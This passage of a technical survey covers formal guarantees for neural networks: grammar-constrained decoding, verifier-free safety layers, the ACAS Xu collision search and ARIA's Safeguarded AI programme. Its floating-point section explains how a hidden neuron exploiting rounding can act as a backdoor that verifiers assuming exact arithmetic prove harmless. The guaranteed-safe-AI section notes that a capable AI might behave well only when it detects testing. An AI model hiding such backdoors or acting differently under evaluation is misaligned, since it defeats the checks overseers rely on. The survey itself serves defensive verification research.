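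Under masking, the first digit is still 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. After a 1, only 100 is possible, so it gets probability 1/2. After a 0, the two remaining outputs get 1/4 each. The mask checks whether a valid ending exists but doesn't account for how likely the model is to reach one.

Masking divides the model's probability for an output by the product of α over all the steps, where α is the total probability of the allowed tokens at a step. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) analyses this effect. For the output 100, α is 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so the probability rises from 1/8 to (1/8)/(1/4) = 1/2. If α were 1/2 at each of ten steps, the probability would be multiplied by 1,024. Outputs with a low probability under the model can therefore become common after masking.

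The exact remedy, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives, uses the probability h(s) that the unconstrained model will turn the text s into a valid output. The program should choose token t with probability

p(t | s) · h(st)/h(s),

where st is the text with t added. In the example, h is 3/8 at the start, 1/2 after a 0 and 1/4 after a 1. The first digit should therefore be 0 with probability (1/2) · (1/2)/(3/8) = 2/3, which gives each valid output its correct share. For a real language model, computing h exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impractical.

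Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, estimate h with a small model trained on 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. The model takes as input the candidate token and the current state of the program that checks the grammar. The correction, SHIM, changes only the relative probabilities of allowed tokens, so the output remains valid.

On 14 grammars for short logical expressions, the simpler of two full versions of SHIM reduced the average divergence from the correct distribution (where zero is a perfect match) from 0.165 to 0.038. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking, probably because it avoided some needlessly long outputs. ASAp, which corrects the distribution by repeated sampling, took 16.6 seconds and did worse than masking on average, but Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples per grammar, before it could converge. SHIM's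 advantage was less consistent on database queries, where plain masking remained best for one of the four queries.

Matching the model's own distribution helps only if the model prefers good answers. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place and rewards it for the quality of the complete output. Training can then make up for some of the harm caused by masking tokens without regard to how good the finished output will be, while the mask still ensures that the output follows the grammar.

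## When can a model meet a specification without an external verifier?

Constraint layers, self-correcting layers and grammar masks share one design: the network proposes an output, and a small piece of code turns it into a permitted one. This makes an external verifier unnecessary if four conditions hold:

1. From what the model observes, the code can decide whether the precondition P applies.
2. Wherever P applies, at least one output satisfies the postcondition Q, or the model may abstain.
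3. The code can compute such an output in the time available.
4. Somebody has proved, once, that the code's result satisfies Q whatever raw output it receives.

Let E(x, y) be the code's result for input x and raw output y, and count abstaining, where the model may do so, as an output that satisfies Q. The proof then establishes that

for every x and every y: P(x) implies Q(x, E(x, y)).

The code's guarantee holds for any y, including the network's output f_w(x), so the network and the code together have that guarantee for all weights w.

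The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An abstract loss of zero also makes an external verifier unnecessary, though it gives only a conditional guarantee.

A designer can sometimes meet the conditions by making the rule stricter. For example, φ₃ is the ACAS Xu rule for head-on encounters at 1,500 to 1,800 feet. If a distance sensor can be wrong by 50 feet, the code cannot determine exactly when φ₃ applies, but it can enforce the rule for every reading from 1,450 to 1,850 feet. Abstaining is less useful for aircraft. Leino and colleagues point out that an unmanned aircraft cannot stop computing in mid-flight, so a backup has to take over whenever the model gives no answer.

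### Five specifications

| Specification | Code can tell when it applies | Permitted output exists | Quick to compute | Proof for all weights | What would supply the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₃: no "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing is missing |
| Payments fit a budget | Yes | If the minimum payments fit | Yes | Yes | Abstaining when they don't fit |
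| Same label within ε of every input | No | Only with abstention | No | No | A Lipschitz bound and abstention |
| No collision during a whole flight | No | Not from every state | Only for small systems | No | A model of both aircraft and limits on where they start |
| No harmful instructions | No | Yes, a refusal | Yes, a refusal | No | A formal definition of harm and a model of its causes |

Suppose three departments must receive at least 20, 30 and 10 from a budget of 100. The code assigns these minimums and divides the remaining 40 by softmax. With raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0, the allocations are about 46.6, 39.8 and 13.6, which add up to 100. No weights can make the total exceed the budget. If the minimums added up to 110, no allocation within the budget could meet them, and the code would have to report this.

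The code cannot guarantee robustness around every input by itself, because the rule compares the label at x with the labels at nearby inputs, which the code does not have access to. A Lipschitz bound supplies the missing information, as long as the model may abstain near the boundaries between classes. Robustness around a fixed list of labelled points is much easier to guarantee, because the code can check whether x lies in the box around one of those points and return that point's label.

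Whether an action breaks the rule against collisions depends on where both aircraft go afterward, so the code must be a shield that includes a model of how they move. The flight must also start in a state from which a safe action will always be available.

A chatbot can always avoid giving harmful instructions by refusing, so a permitted output always exists and can be produced without a search. The difficulty is deciding which requests to refuse. A trained classifier could make that decision, but a proof would then show only that every answer passes the classifier.

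### What still has to be trusted

Even when all four conditions hold, the guarantee depends on the specification, the proof, the code and the arithmetic.

Writing down the specification can introduce mistakes. Most verifiers read properties in the VNN-LIB format. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. The user also has to negate the property by hand, because the format can only express a search for a counterexample. Newer languages such as CAISAR and Vehicle let people write the property almost as they would on paper and generate the long version automatically.

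A proof about an algorithm does not rule out mistakes in the program that implements it. Leino and colleagues prove on paper that their self-correcting procedure is correct, but they run a separate version made of matrix operations for graphics cards. Generating the program from a machine-checked proof, as Chevallier and Whyte did for their loss function, removes this weakness.

### Attacks on the arithmetic

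Computers usually store a network's numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format with about seven significant digits. Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, the numbers it can store are 2 apart. Suppose that x lies between 0.6 and 1, and that part of a network computes

y = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic y equals x, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 0.6. But the running program rounds the sum in brackets to 16,777,216 and returns 0. If it subtracted one large number from the other first, it would return x, so the result also depends on the order of operations.

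An attacker can use the difference between exact arithmetic and the running program's arithmetic to hide a neuron that controls the network's answer. The neuron ReLU(0.5 − y) is always zero in exact arithmetic but 0.5 in the running program. If its weight is large enough, the program gives whatever answer the attacker chose, even though a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic proves that the neuron has no effect.

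Researchers have carried out attacks that exploit the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues describe networks, built by Zombori and colleagues, with backdoors that cannot be detected without accounting for numerical precision. They also describe Jia and Rinard's algorithm, which searches for floating-point counterexamples to properties already certified for real numbers. Szász and colleagues exploit the same weakness with networks that change behaviour depending on the deployment environment.

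A defence against rounding errors has to cover both the prover and the network. Outward rounding is enough for the prover. The program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding errors can only widen an interval. With three digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of the certificates for their recurrent models this way, relying on one assumption, based on measurements, about the accuracy of a mathematical library. They state that the certificates still apply only to the network in exact arithmetic, not to a deployed 32-bit version.

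To cover the network's own rounding, the prover must add an error term for each operation. When a program adds n numbers in this format, in any order, the error is at most about (n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. The three numbers in the example have absolute values that sum to about 2²⁵, so the error could reach 4, and the prover could no longer show that y is at least 0.6. For 51 numbers of absolute value 1, the bound is about 0.00015. Proofs for ordinary networks with reasonable margins can therefore still hold after the error terms are added, although the errors build up over many layers.

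Integer arithmetic avoids the dependence on the order of operations. Networks that use 8-bit integers are common, but they need different verification methods because verifiers designed for real numbers don't apply to them.

A machine-checked proof protects against bugs in the verifier. The verifier Marabou can produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, while another checker, written in the language Imandra, uses exact arithmetic but is slower. Neither checker can detect when the deployed network computes something different from the network in the proof.

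Code that runs after the network avoids most of these problems. Rounding inside the network only changes the raw output y, and the proof covers every y. The self-correcting layer only compares and rearranges scores, which involves no rounding, though its program must handle NaN, the special value that computers return for undefined results. The safety margin in a projection has to cover only the rounding error from the projection's own few operations. A Lipschitz guarantee lacks this advantage because its proof depends on the arithmetic in every layer.

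### The verified network and the running one

Most verifiers analyse a copy of the network in ONNX, a standard exchange format, rather than the program that will run. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion as largely manual and unverified. ONNX has no formal definition of its operations, and its documentation explains convolution in a single sentence. The deployed software may also merge layers or use a different convolution algorithm to suit the hardware.

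In one experiment that Cordeiro and colleagues cite, repeating the same training run on different platforms changed accuracy by 2.9 per cent. In another, differences across a whole image-recognition system, including camera noise, changed it by 6 per cent. Verifying the low-level code itself would close the gap between the model and its implementation, but existing software verifiers have difficulty with programs of this size.

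### From real-world quantities to network inputs

A specification is usually about distances, speeds or people, whereas a network receives a list of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. To prove that a whole program is safe, they need three statements:

- The network has some property P₁, stated in terms of its numerical inputs and outputs.
- Any network with property P₁, together with the code that converts its inputs and outputs, has a property P₂ stated in real-world terms.
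- Any component with property P₂ makes the whole program safe.

External verifiers prove only that the network has P₁, and a mistake in the conversion can make that proof irrelevant. If φ₃ is in feet but the sensor reports metres, an intruder 500 metres (about 1,640 feet) away is within the rule's range, but the rule would not apply because 500 is below its lower limit of 1,500.

The numeric inputs may also include values that mean nothing. A yes-or-no input might use 1 for yes and 0 for no. Restricting the verifier to these two values is accurate but makes verification much slower when there are many such inputs. The usual shortcut allows everything from 0 to 1, so a proof can fail because of an input such as 0.97, which never occurs. Cordeiro and colleagues know of only one language, Vehicle, that supports the whole chain. It translates the network's part for a verifier and passes the result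 to the proof assistant Agda for the proof about the rest of the program.

ACAS Xu can also violate a rule that the network's scores satisfy in every state, because it averages those scores over the states the aircraft might be in. Suppose two head-on states are equally likely. In the first, "clear of conflict" scores 5, strong left scores 6 and the other advisories score 0. In the second, "clear of conflict" scores 5, strong right scores 6 and the others score 0. Both sets of scores satisfy φ₃. The averages are 5 for "clear of conflict" and 3 for each strong turn, so the system picks "clear of conflict", which φ₃ forbids. To prevent this, the designer has to enforce the rule on the averages.

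### From one decision to a whole flight

None of the ten ACAS Xu properties refers to a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested whether the networks prevent collisions. They made the task easy by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A collision means that the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

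Their program works backwards from every possible collision. It divides the collision states into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, it computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeps only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, too far for the system to be active. To keep the number of cases finite, the program rounds positions, speeds and headings before running the networks. It then replays any collision it finds on the original system without rounding.

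The program usually found a real collision in under a minute. In one case, the aircraft was moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, the networks switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π, which is the same direction but a very different number. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. If it was the cause, the embedding failed as well as the network.

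Random simulation found far fewer of these problems. For aircraft at the same altitude, each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, most batches of that size contained none. In 150 million encounters of this second kind, the fastest aircraft to suffer a collision was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

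Bak and Tran obtained a proof for a narrower range of flights, with the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Their program checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no collision. The proof applies to a deployed system only if that system rounds its inputs as the program does, and the program checks for collisions only once per second of flight.

These results concern an early prototype, but they show the limits of a perfect score on the ten properties. A self-correcting layer would guarantee nine of them for all weights, but the proof would not establish whether the aircraft eventually collide.

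### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about consequences for much more capable systems than a collision-avoidance network. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building every such guarantee from three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
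- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not.

Without a world model, a proof can only relate outputs to inputs. This is enough for φ₃ and the budget, which must hold whatever happens in the world. The rules against collisions and harmful instructions concern outcomes, so proving them requires a world model.

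Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the change they want with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

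The verifier can check each output instead of analysing the network. For example, the AI can write a program along with a proof that the program is correct. Finding the proof may be very hard, but a checker can consist of a few hundred lines of code. If the checker rejects everything without a valid proof, this arrangement meets the four conditions. The code can read the proof, rejection is always permitted, checking is usually fast, and the checker's soundness does not depend on the AI's weights. The AI can be arbitrarily large and opaque, though it may produce nothing that passes.

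### The case against

The main objection is that nobody can write the world model or the specification for an open-ended system. Dalrymple and colleagues present much of this objection and then respond to it.

Guaranteeing that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require an extremely detailed world model, because whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and on countless facts about their situation. Forbidding only advice that the system believes to be harmful would avoid this requirement, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute for harm may match human judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a capable system optimises against it. Learning the specification from human behaviour would still leave it ambiguous, because even unlimited data usually fit several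 different sets of preferences.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 85 per cent for an encounter with 159 advisories and 37 per cent for 1,000 steps. A guarantee that accounts for model error can therefore be too weak to be useful unless the model is very accurate.

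Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires the world to be predictable enough for an accurate model. But a model can be accurate without anyone being able to inspect it, and they accept that a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both highly accurate and understandable. They propose instead to allow each person a set of possible behaviours and require the AI to be safe under all of them. This works for a car that must keep its distance from pedestrians, but for a chatbot, a set that includes malicious readers would rule out many useful answers about chemistry and computer science.

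Their broadest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This justifies writing the assumptions down, but doesn't show that a strong guarantee is possible. The objection is therefore persuasive for general conversation, but much weaker for narrow tasks, such as Dalrymple and colleagues' example of machines that synthesise DNA but provably cannot produce certain pathogens. A rule for a whole system can also be easier to write than rules for its parts. For example, nobody can formally define a pedestrian in pixels, but a rule that a car must not hit one needs only positions and speeds.

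### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt described in this literature to put these ideas into practice. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries behind a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only with a mathematical safety guarantee. ARIA hoped this demonstration would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper.

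Dalrymple cancelled the phase of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme that would have funded a team to develop specialised AI. In a November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he explains that general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann is now programme director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18 million was moved from this work to mathematical tools. She also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers to be less likely than before.

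ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems controlled by AI. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and rapid progress has disproved this. The applications now focus on cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists rolling funding for it as open. Work on the underlying theory continues, including a project led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey to develop a quantitative predicate logic for verified machine learning. Predicate logic includes "for every x", which the published result on QLL lacks.

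ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, not to the difficulty of building world models, but the new focus avoids some of that difficulty. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. A firewall observes the data it has to check and can always block them, so its rules can meet the four conditions without a model of human behaviour. People still have to decide which connections to allow. Ammann expects this kind of judgement to become the main thing to audit, because as AI does more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions.
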